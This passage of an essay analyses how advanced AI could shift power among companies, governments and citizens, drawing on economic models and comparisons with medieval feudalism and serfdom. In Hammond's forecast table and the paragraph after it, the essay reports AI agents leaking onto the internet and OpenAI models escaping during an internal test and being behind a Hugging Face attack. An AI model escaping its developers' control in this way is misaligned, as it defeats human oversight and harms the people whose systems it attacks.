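The bottleneck matters less for a company whose assistant people already consult every day. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if all parties had equal access to the best AI, its makers could decide which positions it would argue for. Some companies' models are also more persuasive than others. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. The models outperformed standard campaign advertisements.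 Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

### Why an elite might want a divided public

Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, uses a mathematical model to argue that an elite that can persuade people cheaply might prefer an evenly divided public to one in agreement. In the model, the elite needs at least half the public to support whichever of two policies it wants. It can pay to change opinion, but the cost rises faster than the size of the change. It also knows that it may want the other policy later.

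Suppose the cost of moving support, in millions of pounds, is the square of the number of points moved, so 10 points cost £100 million and 20 points cost £400 million. The elite values getting its way at £400 million a year. This year 65 per cent of people already support the policy it wants, but there is an even chance that it will want the opposite next year.

If the elite does nothing now and changes its mind next year, it will have to shift opinion by 15 points, at a cost of £225 million. The chance of that is even, so the expected cost is £112.5 million. If the elite instead spends £25 million now to bring support down to 60 per cent, changing its mind would cost £100 million, and the total expected cost falls to £75 million. The elite therefore pays to weaken a majority that agrees with it. Kunievsky proves that in this model a single elite never moves opinion away from an even split,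 and that it moves opinion towards one faster as persuasion gets cheaper.

Competition between elites can reverse the result and make the public more united. Suppose a rival elite with opposite aims will govern next year. The rival could overturn a 65 per cent majority for £225 million and gain £400 million, so the majority offers the first elite no protection. But if the first elite pays £25 million to raise support to 70 per cent, overturning the majority would cost as much as the rival would gain, and the rival leaves the majority alone. Kunievsky calls such positions "semi-lock" regions.

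Very cheap persuasion removes this protection. At a tenth of the cost, shifting opinion by 50 points would take only £250 million, so the rival could overturn even unanimous public opinion. In Kunievsky's simulations of a long contest, opinion then moves back towards an even split. At the costs Simon cites, between about half and three quarters of the old level, the safe majority in this example would rise only from 70 per cent to between 73 and 79 per cent.

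Elections continue in every version of the model, and the winning policy always has enough public support, but the elites have paid for much of that support. Kunievsky doesn't assume their aims are selfish, and a government trying to build consent for a good policy would face the same incentives. The model assumes that money reliably changes public opinion and that the public never notices or resists the persuasion. The experiments on covert persuasion and unwanted outreach give reason to doubt both assumptions.

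### Whether votes are power enough

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects that the underclass picture treats capital as the only kind of power and ignores law, democracy and institutions. The objection is serious because ownership depends on those institutions. A billionaire's shares are entries in a register that courts enforce, and a parliament can tax them, break up the company or give every citizen a claim on its profits. The imaginary country described above would have fared better with a constitution that stopped one parliament from binding the next for thirty years, or a law that required the state to keep enough staff to run its own systems.

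Krier also argues that an economy run entirely by superintelligent machines would still serve humans, because the machines would not produce things for their own enjoyment, but this argument doesn't establish which humans the economy would serve.

Retired people are the best evidence that votes can protect those who don't work. They can't strike, and most have no prospect of a better job, yet few politicians dare to cut their pensions. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay on Borretti's website, mentions older people's political power as one reason democracy might survive advanced AI. But it describes a democracy that doesn't need its voters as fragile, because the system would continue mainly out of habit.

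The comparison with pensioners is encouraging but incomplete. Pensioners live on taxes from an economy that still needs workers, many of whom expect to draw pensions themselves. If a government refused to leave office after losing an election, pensioners would also rely on younger people to strike, march or disobey orders, whereas a population made up entirely of pensioners would have only its votes.

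Those votes count for a lot at present. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* cites estimates that each additional percentage point of unemployment reduces the governing party's vote share by about one point. It predicts a real backlash if unemployment rises by two points and people blame AI, though it describes that threshold as a guess. It also notes that people judge the economy partly by what happens to their friends and neighbours, so job losses can sway far more voters than just those who lose their jobs. In an April Fox News poll, no more than 1 per cent of Americans named AI as the country's most important issue, which suggests that most of this electoral pressure has yet to appear.

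Acemoglu's argument is harder for Krier to answer because it concerns what sustains the institutions. He told Lichtenberg that shared prosperity was liberal democracy's main promise and held it together, but that the promise broke down as economies moved away from industry. Educated people came to dominate the centre-left, working-class voters moved right, and the two groups lost touch with each other. He wants tax rules, competition policy and research to favour AI that makes workers more productive, and he wants a stronger safety net. He doesn't think liberal democracy could survive if 50 to 70 per cent of people became jobless and felt dispensable.

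Acemoglu is describing a loss of dignity as well as income, so a generous allowance might not be enough to prevent it. His threshold is an untested judgement, because no democracy has had so many people who wanted work and could not find it. But it is not far outside the range of professional forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's rapid-progress scenario, economists' predictions for the share of people in the labour force in 2050 range from roughly 45 to 65 per cent. At the low end, most people would be outside the labour force. Many of them would be students, parents or pensioners who don't feel dispensable, and democracy's prospects might depend on how many of the others did feel dispensable.

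## Whether the nation state would break up or grow stronger

Votes protect people only while the government they elect can tax, police and regulate. The argument's seventh step is that governments would lose this ability because companies would take over their functions or make the important decisions behind the scenes. But AI could also give a government more control over its people than any state has had. Hammond has written about both possibilities, in his 2023 scenario and in a 2025 paper with two co-authors.

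### A government that falls behind

In the scenario, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond compares AI with the printing press, which in his account led to civil wars and uprisings before it helped to create the nation state. He argues that institutions depend on how hard it is to find people, bargain with them and check that they keep their word. America's federal agencies suit how hard these tasks were in the early twentieth century. If AI changes this and the government barely adapts, private organisations will do much of the government's work better than it does.

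Hammond's model for this is the airport, where travellers accept face scanners and body searches. A private operator doesn't have to respect people's rights as fully as a government does, it has a reputation to protect, and it can keep people out. As AI makes forgery, cheating and drone attacks easier, Hammond expects schools, online platforms and whole neighbourhoods to offer safety on similar terms.

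By the early 2030s in the scenario, three people directing teams of AI agents can build a company worth billions, and regulators can't keep track of the economy. AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, so businesses take their disputes to private AI judges. Tax revenue falls because income moves from wages to capital and AI accountants devise increasingly complicated partnerships. In the late 2030s families leave the state schools, neighbourhoods buy their own drones, and Washington hands more of its administration to contractors. After 2040 many cities become company towns, which pay for security out of land rents and scan every vehicle at the gate, while militias threaten people who stay outside. The scenario ends with engineers in one of these free cities about to switch on a model that may be superintelligent, and nobody can stop them.

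Elsewhere in the same scenario, strong states use AI to conquer their failed neighbours. Hammond is therefore predicting only that slow governments will fail, not that states will disappear. The threat of conquest also makes the American patchwork look temporary, because a scattering of rich cities would tempt any government with an effective automated army.

Hammond dated his first steps to between 2024 and 2027, so most of them should be visible by now.

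| Forecast for 2024 to 2027 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Most content on the internet is synthetic | Unclear, because nobody has a reliable count |
| News media and Hollywood lead the fight against AI | Held |
| Office automation has an effect like the downsizing of the late 1990s | Not yet visible in employment |
| AI agents leak onto the internet and infect computers | Partly held |
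| Governments rush to nationalise computing power and telecoms | Not held, though Washington has restricted access to some models |
| Science starts to accelerate | Held |

Hammond's forecast about the media was easy, since Hollywood's writers were already on strike, partly over AI, while he was working on the scenario. Forecasting escaped agents was much harder. The law firm Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status* adds that the OpenAI models behind the Hugging Face attack were the company's most advanced and had escaped onto the open internet during an internal test. Hammond had imagined fairly weak agents spreading like the Morris worm, a program that disabled thousands of computers in 1988. The escape of a leading company's best models counts against one of his later forecasts, that the biggest models would prove easy to control.

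One of Hammond's forecasts for 2028 to 2031, that many hurried AI bills will fail to pass, seems to be coming true early. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that eleven bills had passed a House committee in July but none had reached the House floor. Congress is slow to act on most things, though, so this is weak evidence. The record so far can't confirm or refute the core of the scenario, in which private providers take over courts, policing and regulation, because Hammond doesn't expect much of that before the 2030s.

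### The narrow corridor

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) treats the collapse of state authority as one of two dangers. It borrows the idea of a "narrow corridor" from a 2019 book by Acemoglu and Robinson. In this account, a free society needs a state strong enough to keep order and provide services, and a society organised enough to restrain that state. Countries stay free only while both grow stronger together. Too weak a state results in an "absent Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state, and too weak a society results in a "despotic Leviathan".

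*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) used AI models to place countries on these two scales over time. Britain and the United States end up inside the corridor. China leaves it for state dominance after 1949, as does Iran after 1979. The Democratic Republic of the Congo ends with low scores for both state and society. These placements closely match the book's own, but the models were probably trained on the book and its reviews, so the placements illustrate the theory without testing it.

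Bullock and colleagues argue that the corridor is narrow because governments and citizens' groups both keep trying to gain power, the right balance differs from country to country, and new technology can upset it. Industrialisation, for example, brought workers together in large numbers, which made mass protest easier to organise and harder to suppress. AI could strengthen states by helping them watch people, or it could give private groups abilities that overwhelm the state.

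Much depends on what the political scientist James C. Scott called legibility, meaning how well a government can see and measure its society. In Hammond's 2023 scenario, society becomes less legible because people move into private channels and agencies receive more data than they can process. In the 2025 paper, AI lets a government follow trends and individuals in real time. Both could be right about different governments, since the same tools would help states that adopted them and leave the others behind.

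Governments may find AI hard to adopt. Bullock and colleagues cite a trial in which an AI system identified fraudulent firms for a tax department, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The department was still slow and inconsistent in acting on the warnings because it had no clear procedure for handling them. A government like that could have excellent AI and still lose control of its tax base.

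The corridor is a flawed guide to AI because it counts companies and ordinary citizens together as society. If a government and three AI companies were evenly matched and nobody else had any influence, state and society would seem to be in balance, although most people would have no practical agency. A state can also grow weaker relative to its suppliers while it grows stronger relative to its citizens, so "break up or grow stronger" is partly a false choice.

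### A merger of AI companies and the security state

Carvalho describes a third possibility, in which the leading AI companies and the security agencies merge into what he calls the "AI complex". He expects it to form in stages:

1. Fear of falling behind China leads the government to exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy, copyright and privacy.
2. The government helps to finance the companies, and favours those most likely to reach AGI first over a larger number of weaker competitors.
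3. Because a trained model is a file of numbers that a spy could copy, and because it might help someone design weapons, the government also takes charge of the companies' security. The boundary between the two then disappears.

Carvalho thinks the complex could go on to absorb much of the economy. Government backing would let its companies borrow cheaply and buy up energy suppliers, chipmakers and software firms. They could also raise prices steeply for customers who depend on them. For example, an accountancy firm might dismiss most of its staff, pay £2 million a year for an AI system and make a profit of £5 million. If it can't rehire quickly or switch to another system, the supplier can raise the price to almost £7 million before the firm would do better to close. Competing suppliers would prevent this, but the government might have limited their number.

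The complex would also gain something like the power to strike, which workers are losing. It could withdraw its systems from a company or a whole country. It could even give a disfavoured customer a slightly worse model, which would be hard to prove.

Carvalho argues that governments would not slow AI down to avoid this, because they need the growth. The US Treasury puts the gap between the government's promised spending and expected revenue at $79.5 trillion over 75 years, nearly all of it from pensions and health care for older people. Events in September 2026 fit this argument. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all supported a slower pace of development, but President Trump dismissed the idea and called the claim that AI would take over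 the world a "hoax".

A government can become dependent on its suppliers without formally merging with them. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, quotes a Palantir executive who said in 2021 that the company aimed to become "the US government's central operating system". Veitch's claim that AI will escape the law in democracies and dictatorships alike seems too strong. He reasons that an autonomous AI agent is not a legal person, so the law can't classify its conduct as legal or illegal. But a dog isn't a legal person either, and courts deal with dog bites by holding the owner responsible. Veitch is more convincing on the practical point that once tax, health and defence departments run on software they can't easily replace, a government may be unable in practice to dismiss its supplier, even though it has the right to.

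### If advanced AI becomes cheap

Carvalho finished his paper days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an openly available model that could reason about as well as leading American ones. DeepSeek had reportedly trained its previous model for $5.58 million, probably less than a tenth of what American companies were spending. If AGI turns out to be similarly cheap, small organisations could run it on their own computers and every country could have its own. Developers would earn less, and threatening to cut off a customer would be much less effective.

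Carvalho still expects some concentration. Even if training is cheap, running a model on difficult problems may take a lot of computing power. Profits could also move to companies that build applications on top of the models, much as Google and Amazon gained more from the internet than the makers of network equipment did. A company with a small lead could then expand very fast because it could add AI agents instead of hiring people.

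Cheap AI would also increase the danger of an absent Leviathan, since criminals and militias could use it too. A government might respond by restricting who may develop or run powerful models. That would protect the few licensed companies from competition and lead back to the AI complex.

### What automation does to public budgets

Hammond and Carvalho both expect governments to run short of money as income moves from wages to capital. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large this effect could be in the European Union. EU governments tax labour income at an average of 37.0 per cent and capital income at 19.6 per cent, so they lose about 17p whenever £1 of income moves from a worker to an owner of capital.

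In the study's model of the EU in 2023, capital performs about 54 per cent of tasks in the private sector and 22 per cent in public services such as health and education. The main scenario raises these shares by 5 and 2.5 percentage points, respectively. Each newly automated task costs 20 per cent less at first. Tax rates don't change, everyone stays employed, and firms can rent as much capital as they want at a fixed price.

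The economy then grows by 12 per cent and wages rise by 2.8 per cent, but income from capital rises by 23 per cent. Tax receipts grow more slowly than the economy, and the deficit increases by 0.87 per cent of value added (roughly national income before consumption taxes). Almost all of this increase comes from the shift in income from labour to capital. Labour's share falls by about 4.5 percentage points, which, multiplied by the tax gap of 0.174, adds about 0.8 per cent of value added to the deficit.

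This result is based on the assumption that people receive more health care and education as they grow richer. If governments froze these services at their current levels, the deficit would shrink. The table shows the change in the deficit under each policy, in percentage points of value added.

| Scenario | Services grow with demand | Services frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | +0.87 | −1.54 |
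| Twice as much automation | +1.77 | −3.11 |
| No increase in the amount of capital | +0.47 | −0.34 |
| Foreigners own the added capital and pay no local tax on its income | +2.9 | +2.9 |
| Foreigners own the added capital and pay local tax on its income | +0.8 | +0.2 |

In the main scenario, governments could expand services by 7.3 per cent without a larger deficit, but people would want 11.3 per cent more. Automating public services faster doesn't help, because it moves still more income to lightly taxed capital. The effect ranges from 0.41 points in Luxembourg, where the gap between the two tax rates is among the smallest, to 1.43 in Slovakia, where the gap is widest.

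Bastani and colleagues present these as scenarios, not forecasts. They probably understate the pressure by assuming full employment, since people who lost their jobs would pay less tax and claim more benefits. But they also assume that pensions and other cash benefits grow as fast as the economy. If benefits rose only with wages, the saving would be about 1.5 points, which would more than cancel the increase in the deficit, though pensions would lag behind economic growth.

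The study concerns a modest amount of automation, but its tax rates give a rough idea of the extreme case. Taxes on labour and capital now raise about 29 per cent of value added in the EU. If all income went to capital, the same rates would raise about 20 per cent. In an economy ten times as large, they would still raise almost seven times as much money as today. So full automation need not bankrupt a government, and Hammond's forecast of falling revenue depends on owners hiding their income or moving it out of reach. The large increases in the table come from foreign owners who pay no local tax, so countries that import their AI have more reason to worry than the United States.

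### Countries without frontier AI

Leicht argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, that Americans who fear joining a permanent underclass are among the best protected people in the world, because they can vote for a government with the power to tax, regulate or seize the leading AI companies. The 193 countries without such companies don't have this power, but AI will still disrupt their economies. A German exporter can lose its customers to an American rival that uses better AI, even if nobody in Germany uses AI.

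Foreign governments would also struggle to tax the profits. Carvalho points out that an AI company can own its software through a subsidiary in a tax haven and have the subsidiary charge the local branch so much for using it that the branch reports hardly any profit. Sales taxes would raise little if many customers had lost their jobs.

In 2026 access to advanced AI models became uncertain. Leicht reports that when Anthropic gave limited access to its Mythos model in April, the first list of users included no company or government outside the United States, and that Washington intervened when Anthropic wanted to extend the list. The US government later used export controls in a dispute with the company, effectively cutting off worldwide access to another model, Claude Fable 5. Leicht argues that even a two-month delay could matter in cyber warfare or financial trading, where a model has to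 beat a rival's model.

Leicht thinks the obvious response, for a country to build its own AI, is a trap. A government that makes its companies use an inferior domestic model raises their costs. They then need protection from foreign competitors, and so do the companies that buy from them. Taiwan and South Korea protected their industries and later returned successfully to world markets, but they were growing faster than the countries they had to catch up with. Europe, with its ageing population, would be trying to catch up with economies that were accelerating.

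Leicht would rather countries traded for access. They could offer American companies land, electricity and political support for data centres in return for a guaranteed share of the computing power. Some, such as the Netherlands and South Korea, already control parts of the chip supply chain. Others could specialise in manufacturing, which AI companies will need however capable their models become. Leicht admits that this would make countries deeply dependent on the United States, and that such advantages are temporary.

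People in peripheral countries might live well. Leicht expects their incomes to keep growing at roughly today's pace while incomes in the leading countries grow much faster. Whole nations would then resemble the bottom tier described at the start, comfortable but with no say in the most important decisions.

A country whose economy still ran on human work might have one political advantage, which Leicht doesn't discuss. Its government would still need workers and taxpayers, so its citizens would keep bargaining power that Americans might be losing. French voters, for example, could matter more to their government than American voters did to theirs, even if France had less influence in the world. This would last only as long as France stayed independent and kept its most productive people from leaving.

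### The balance at the end of 2026

Comparing AI companies' market values with state budgets makes the companies look stronger than they are. Carvalho notes that Nvidia's market value rose from $338 billion just before ChatGPT appeared to more than $3.3 trillion at the end of 2024. That was about half of US federal spending that year. But market value is what investors would pay for all of a company's future profits. Nvidia's profit in the financial year that ended in January 2025 was about $73 billion, or roughly 1 per cent of federal spending.

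Smaller states are in a weaker position relative to AI companies. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced the Stargate data-centre project, with a planned budget of $500 billion over four years. That averages $125 billion a year, which is more than the New Zealand government's total annual spending but less than 2 per cent of US federal spending.

The companies' greater advantage is that they still largely decide how fast the technology develops. OpenAI's promise to slow down when necessary, for example, leaves the company to judge when that is. A company can also lift limits it set for itself, and its competitors don't have to adopt the same limits.

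Congress is considering whether to take over some of these decisions. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act, which goes furthest, would place government evaluators inside the companies, allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others. The evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, which matters because a company could gain a great deal of power from a model it never sold.

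None of the three has become law, but the executive branch has acted without Congress. In June, Trump signed an order that set up what Buchanan calls a voluntary vetting regime for advanced models. Leicht says the order gives the government exclusive access to these models for up to 30 days before release. A White House body called the SI Force has told the leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's current practice into law.

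The security agencies are both regulators and customers. In early December the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government networks, called for immediate upgrades to cryptography in response to disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. The state thus learned about a threat to its own secrets from private companies. Leicht also mentions early press reports that the NSA may have used Mythos for offensive hacking while America's adversaries had no access to it.

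So far, events look more like an early version of Carvalho's merger than Hammond's break-up. The main difference is that the government has added controls, whereas Carvalho expected it mostly to remove them. The American state is slow to pass laws, as Hammond assumed, but it has been quick to use the president's existing powers over trade and security. Ordinary people benefit from an executive strong enough to restrain the companies, but as voters they have less influence over export controls and private negotiations than over legislation. The SAFE AI Act would write many of these powers into law, but apart from emergency orders to halt a model, most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect.

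## How well the comparison with medieval Europe holds

Hammond's gated cities somewhat resemble medieval lordships, because private owners provide the security and decide who may enter. The America of 2026 does not, because the government still restrains AI companies. But medieval lords relied on peasants to feed them, whereas the argument about AI concerns owners who no longer rely on anyone.

### What medieval lords controlled

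The best-known description of feudalism comes from the French historian Marc Bloch, whose *Feudal Society* appeared in 1939 and 1940. In passages reproduced in michaelgheller's *Marc Bloch on the Feudal Society*, Bloch lists a subject peasantry, a ruling class of specialised warriors, grants of land in place of salaries, personal ties of obedience and protection, and fragmented public authority. Money circulated too slowly for rulers to pay officials, so they rewarded supporters with land and the income from the people on it.

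The basic unit was the manor, an estate whose lord collected the revenue and had authority over the tenants. A tenant who disputed how many days he had to work on the lord's fields would usually take the case to the lord's own court. Many tenants were serfs, who could not freely leave but were not slaves. *Marc Bloch, Historian of Servitude* names three marks of serfdom in Bloch's work: a regular payment called chevage, a ban on marrying outside the lord's group of dependants, and the lord's claim on a dead serf's property.

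Warriors had a better bargain. A vassal swore loyalty and military service to a lord and usually received a fief (land or another source of income) in return. The agreement bound both sides, and a lord who broke it lost his rights. Bloch tells of Norman nobles who refused their duke's gifts of jewels, arms and horses because they wanted land, which would let them keep many knights of their own and leave the duke unable to do the same. Later barons applied the idea of a two-sided contract to kings, and Bloch traces Magna Carta and the first parliaments partly to this.

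Medieval societies were less tidy than the churchmen's division into those who prayed, those who fought and those who worked. Bloch stresses that no country became completely feudal, that many peasants owned land outright, and that the idea of the state never disappeared.

### The dispute over the word

Many medieval historians avoid the word "feudalism", which medieval people did not use. Brown (1974) explains in *The Tyranny of a Construct* that legal scholars and antiquaries assembled the concept centuries later. Writers were using the phrase "feudal system" by 1800 and the word "feudalism" by the mid-nineteenth century. Brown quotes the legal historian F. W. Maitland, who credited the seventeenth-century scholar Henry Spelman with introducing the idea of a feudal system to England and dated its fullest development to the mid-eighteenth century.

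Brown complained that the concept of feudalism makes historians worse at their job. Those who expect to find a system overlook evidence that doesn't fit it, and rank countries by how closely they match an ideal that nobody at the time was trying to achieve. She wanted historians to use "feudal" only for matters involving fiefs and to drop "feudalism".

Twenty years later Susan Reynolds attacked even the narrow meaning. In *Fiefs and Vassals* (1994) she argued that the familiar picture of vassals holding fiefs owed more to sixteenth-century lawyers than to medieval practice. The lawyers had relied on a collection of treatises from twelfth-century Lombardy, which was a poor guide to what courts in France or England did. The economic historian Mark Koyama summarises the dispute in Broadstreet's *Feudalism as a Contested Concept in Historical Political Economy*. He thinks western Europe had a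 distinctive system of government between about 1000 and 1300, and that social scientists can reasonably call it feudal.

Koyama's position seems fair as long as writers say what they mean by "feudalism". But the historians' objection matters for forecasts, because people who think of feudalism as a single system tend to assume that if one part returns, the rest will too. Private courts, serfdom and oaths could return separately.

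### Comparing the parts

| Medieval Europe | Nearest equivalent with advanced AI | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Manors | A company that owns a town's homes and power supply and also governs it | Good |
| Private courts | Disputes settled by a company's AI judge | Good only if public courts can't overrule it |
| Armed followers | Automated guards | Poor, because followers could change sides |
| Fiefs | Shares, posts or a guaranteed supply of computing power | Partial |
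| Oaths between lord and vassal | Contracts between owners and their favourites | Poor, because the favourites can't enforce them |
| Serfdom | Dependence on an allowance | Poor, because nobody wants the labour |
| Weak kings | Weak national governments | Good for a patchwork of private lordships, bad for a despotic rentier state |

The comparison depends partly on how a ruler rewards supporters. A salary or a block of shares can make a supporter rich, but a fief also let him raise troops. The closest modern equivalent would be computing power and robots under the supporter's own control, and a ruler who had learned from the Norman duke's experience would pay in money instead. The protected class would then be well-paid courtiers, who could ask for favours but would lack the military power that the barons used to force King John to accept Magna Carta.

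Some evidence suggests that the vassals' military strength both restrained kings and made them safer. In a study Koyama describes, the political scientists Lisa Blaydes and Eric Chaney compared how long rulers lasted in western Europe and the Islamic world. Reigns were similar in length until the tenth century, after which European rulers began to stay in power longer, partly because fewer were overthrown. Blaydes and Chaney attribute this to the landed warriors European kings had to bargain with. Sultans relied more on mamluks, soldiers imported as slaves, so they had less need to bargain with local notables. Koyama notes that historians have ignored the study and would dispute some of its account of how feudalism arose.

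If Blaydes and Chaney are right, mamluks are a better model for automated force than knights. Mamluks came from far away, owed their position to the ruler and freed him from depending on local landowners. They were also hard to control. In 1250 the mamluks in Egypt killed the sultan, and they then ruled the country for more than 250 years.

The medieval division of society into those who pray, those who fight and those who work is the part of the comparison that fits worst. Machines would do the work and most of the fighting, and could also write sermons, so most people would not belong to any of the three orders.

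### Lords needed their peasants

Carvalho argues that an AI oligarchy would differ from feudalism because it would end the mutual dependence between rulers and ruled. Feudal lords specialised in violence and could not grow their own food or run their estates alone, so they lived among people they needed. A typical household had a steward to manage the estate, a marshal to enforce discipline, a clerk to keep the accounts, and a butler, a butcher and a blacksmith. By custom, these people and the peasants had some claims on the lord, including protection.

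A lord also had a selfish reason to protect his village. If raiders killed or drove off half of its families, half of the fields might go unploughed, and he would lose much of his income. An owner whose robots plough the fields loses nothing when the neighbours leave, and may even gain some land. Carvalho therefore thinks the brutal feudal hierarchy could look humane by comparison.

His account of medieval life is slightly idealized. Peasants often needed protection mainly from other lords, and Bloch describes the manor as an extension of older methods "whereby men exploited men". Still, because lords and peasants depended on each other, even an unkind lord had a reason to keep his peasants alive and able to work.

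Peasants also depended less on their lord than he did on them. Morozov points out in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* that peasants in the simplest version of the feudal economy had their own tools and animals and access to common land. Lords rarely interfered in how they farmed, and took part of what they produced by appealing to custom or law, backed by the threat of violence. If the lord had vanished, the peasants could have kept feeding themselves and kept more of the harvest. In the AI scenario the dependence is reversed, because people who lived on an allowance and had no land or machines could not feed themselves if the owners vanished.

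This mismatch is complete only when machines can do nearly everything. An AI company that still needs electricians, researchers and customers is more like a medieval lord than like the owner Carvalho describes.

### What happened when workers became scarce

If being needed gives people bargaining power, medieval workers should have gained when there were fewer of them, and in England they did. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of the population in 1348 and 1349, and the survivors asked for higher wages. In 1351 Parliament passed the Statute of Labourers, which ordered them to accept what they had earned before the plague, but many employers were desperate and paid more anyway. By the mid-fifteenth century, labourers' real wages were roughly double their pre-plague level and serfdom was dying out.

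In much of eastern Europe, scarce labor went together with harsher treatment of peasants. Russian peasants were free to move in 1550 but were serfs a century later. Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, offers an explanation. From the late fifteenth century Moscow was almost constantly at war and needed a large class of military servants. It could not pay them from taxes, so it gave them estates. But newly conquered land to the east and southeast drew peasants away, and an estate without peasants was worth little, so the government gradually took away the peasants' right to leave.

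Domar's general claim is that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can't all exist together. Where land is plentiful, a free family can farm for itself, so nobody can hire it without paying it nearly everything it produces. Landowners can then live without working only if the state ties the family down. Where land is scarce and people are plentiful, wages fall to the minimum needed to live. The workers then become free, "provided they stay poor" as Domar remarks, because owning them is pointless when landowners can collect rent.

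The numbers below are invented to illustrate this, and the last row extends Domar's reasoning to machines. A family needs 40 sacks of grain a year to survive.

| Situation | Most a free family can earn | Gain from owning the family |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful land | 100 | 60 |
| Scarce land | 45 | 5 |
| Machines do the same work for 20 sacks | 20 | −20 |

By this reasoning, AI would have the opposite effect to the Black Death, because it would add an enormous number of workers who need no land of their own and cost little to keep. Serfdom would then be one of the least likely results, because a serf would cost more to feed than he produced. The closest medieval comparison would be the crowded England of about 1300, where serfdom was already declining and a growing number of people had no land.

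The last row assumes that machines are very cheap. In Restrepo's model, replacing a worker takes a lot of valuable computing power, so wages stay well above the cost of survival. An unscrupulous ruler could then still profit from forced labour, but the gain would be tiny compared with the income from the machines.

The risk of coercion may be greater before full automation, while a few skills remain scarce and valuable. Domar points out that Russia's richest landowners favoured free movement because they could lure peasants away from smaller landowners, who wanted to stop it. Large AI companies can likewise outbid everyone else for researchers, so the pressure to keep researchers from moving might come from smaller rivals or from governments afraid of losing secrets.

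### Why scarcity did not free everyone

Domar admitted that his theory predicted the wrong result for England after the plague. He acknowledged that a shortage of workers makes them more valuable, which helps them if they are free, but also gives landowners more reason to take away their freedom. The outcome then depends on politics. He suggested that English landowners failed to unite because the plague had hit some estates harder than others. Those who had lost the most peasants wanted to attract new ones, while those who had lost few wanted to stop theirs from leaving.

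He would have liked a more economic explanation, that landowners had switched to sheep, which need plenty of land but few workers. The figures he could find didn't support it, since England exported less wool in the century after the plague.

The historian Robert Brenner put more weight on class conflict. In *Agrarian class structure and economic development in pre-industrial Europe* (1976), he attacked explanations based only on population and trade. After 1350 there was more land per person in both halves of Europe, but serfdom declined in the west and intensified in the east. Brenner argued that many western villages had strong institutions, which helped peasants resist their lords together. In much of the east, lords had directed settlement and villages were less able to organise.

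*Labour scarcity and labour coercion* (Klein and Ogilvie, 2018) tested Domar's idea on 11,670 villages in eighteenth-century Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic. The villages all had the same state and laws, so national politics could not explain the differences. In most villages, 10 per cent more land per household went with about 2 to 3 per cent more forced labour by people alone, and 5 to 10 per cent more by people working with animals. The effect weakened where land was most plentiful, probably because serfs there needed most of their time to keep themselves alive.

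Klein and Ogilvie found that nearby towns did almost nothing to reduce forced labour in Bohemia. Workers might have gained from labour scarcity if they could have escaped to towns, but only 7 per cent of people in societies that still had serfdom in 1750 lived in towns of more than 5,000, compared with 17 to 19 per cent elsewhere. Bohemian towns also often restricted rural crafts that competed with their own. The study shows that scarcity made existing serfdom harsher, but it can't show why Bohemia still had serfdom when England did not. Brenner's explanation of that difference may be right.

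Being needed does not by itself protect workers. English labourers could also find another employer, but Russian peasants, who were needed too, lost the right to look for one. If advanced AI left people unneeded, they would start with less than either group, so their ability to organise and to move somewhere that would accept them would matter even more.

### Technofeudalism and its critics

Some writers think a kind of feudalism has already arrived. The economist and former Greek finance minister Yanis Varoufakis argues in *The Political Economy of Technofeudalism* that "cloud capital", the networks, software and algorithms behind platforms such as Amazon, has replaced ordinary capital as the main source of power. He says it can shape what people do as well as produce things. In his account, businesses that sell through a platform are its vassals and pay it fees he calls "cloud rent", while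 everyone who posts a video or writes a review is a "cloud-serf" who improves the platform without pay.

A firm that makes a kettle for £60 and sells it for £100 from its own shop keeps £40. If nearly all its customers shop on one platform, and the platform takes £30 in rent, the firm keeps £10. Varoufakis thinks that such rent has displaced profit as the main driver of the economy, and that the platforms are not really markets because one company's algorithm decides which buyers meet which sellers.

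The description of the fees is more convincing than the comparison with serfs. Someone who stops posting videos may lose friends or income but won't be punished in a lord's court, as a serf could be. Varoufakis's theory also assumes that the owners need many people, because users supply the data and the ordinary capitalist sector still produces everything of value that the platforms tax. Carvalho thinks this kind of technofeudalism is not such a large break with the past, because human skill remains essential. Under full automation, the owners would need neither human workers nor cloud-serfs.

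Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, thinks leftists use feudal language because they can no longer explain capitalism. He separates two meanings of feudalism. Marxists usually mean an economy in which lords use force to take what peasants produce, whereas capitalists hire workers who have to sell their labour to live. Other historians mean a political order in which people live at the mercy of private power, and contrast it with a state that enforces the law equally.

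Morozov questions whether the use of force shows that capitalism is ending. If capitalism has always relied on conquest, theft and cheap resources from poorer countries, as the sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein argued, then finding these practices today doesn't show that it is ending. In a 2023 interview with Jacobin, Morozov said that Marxists need to drop their bias towards the factory to understand how capitalism works now.

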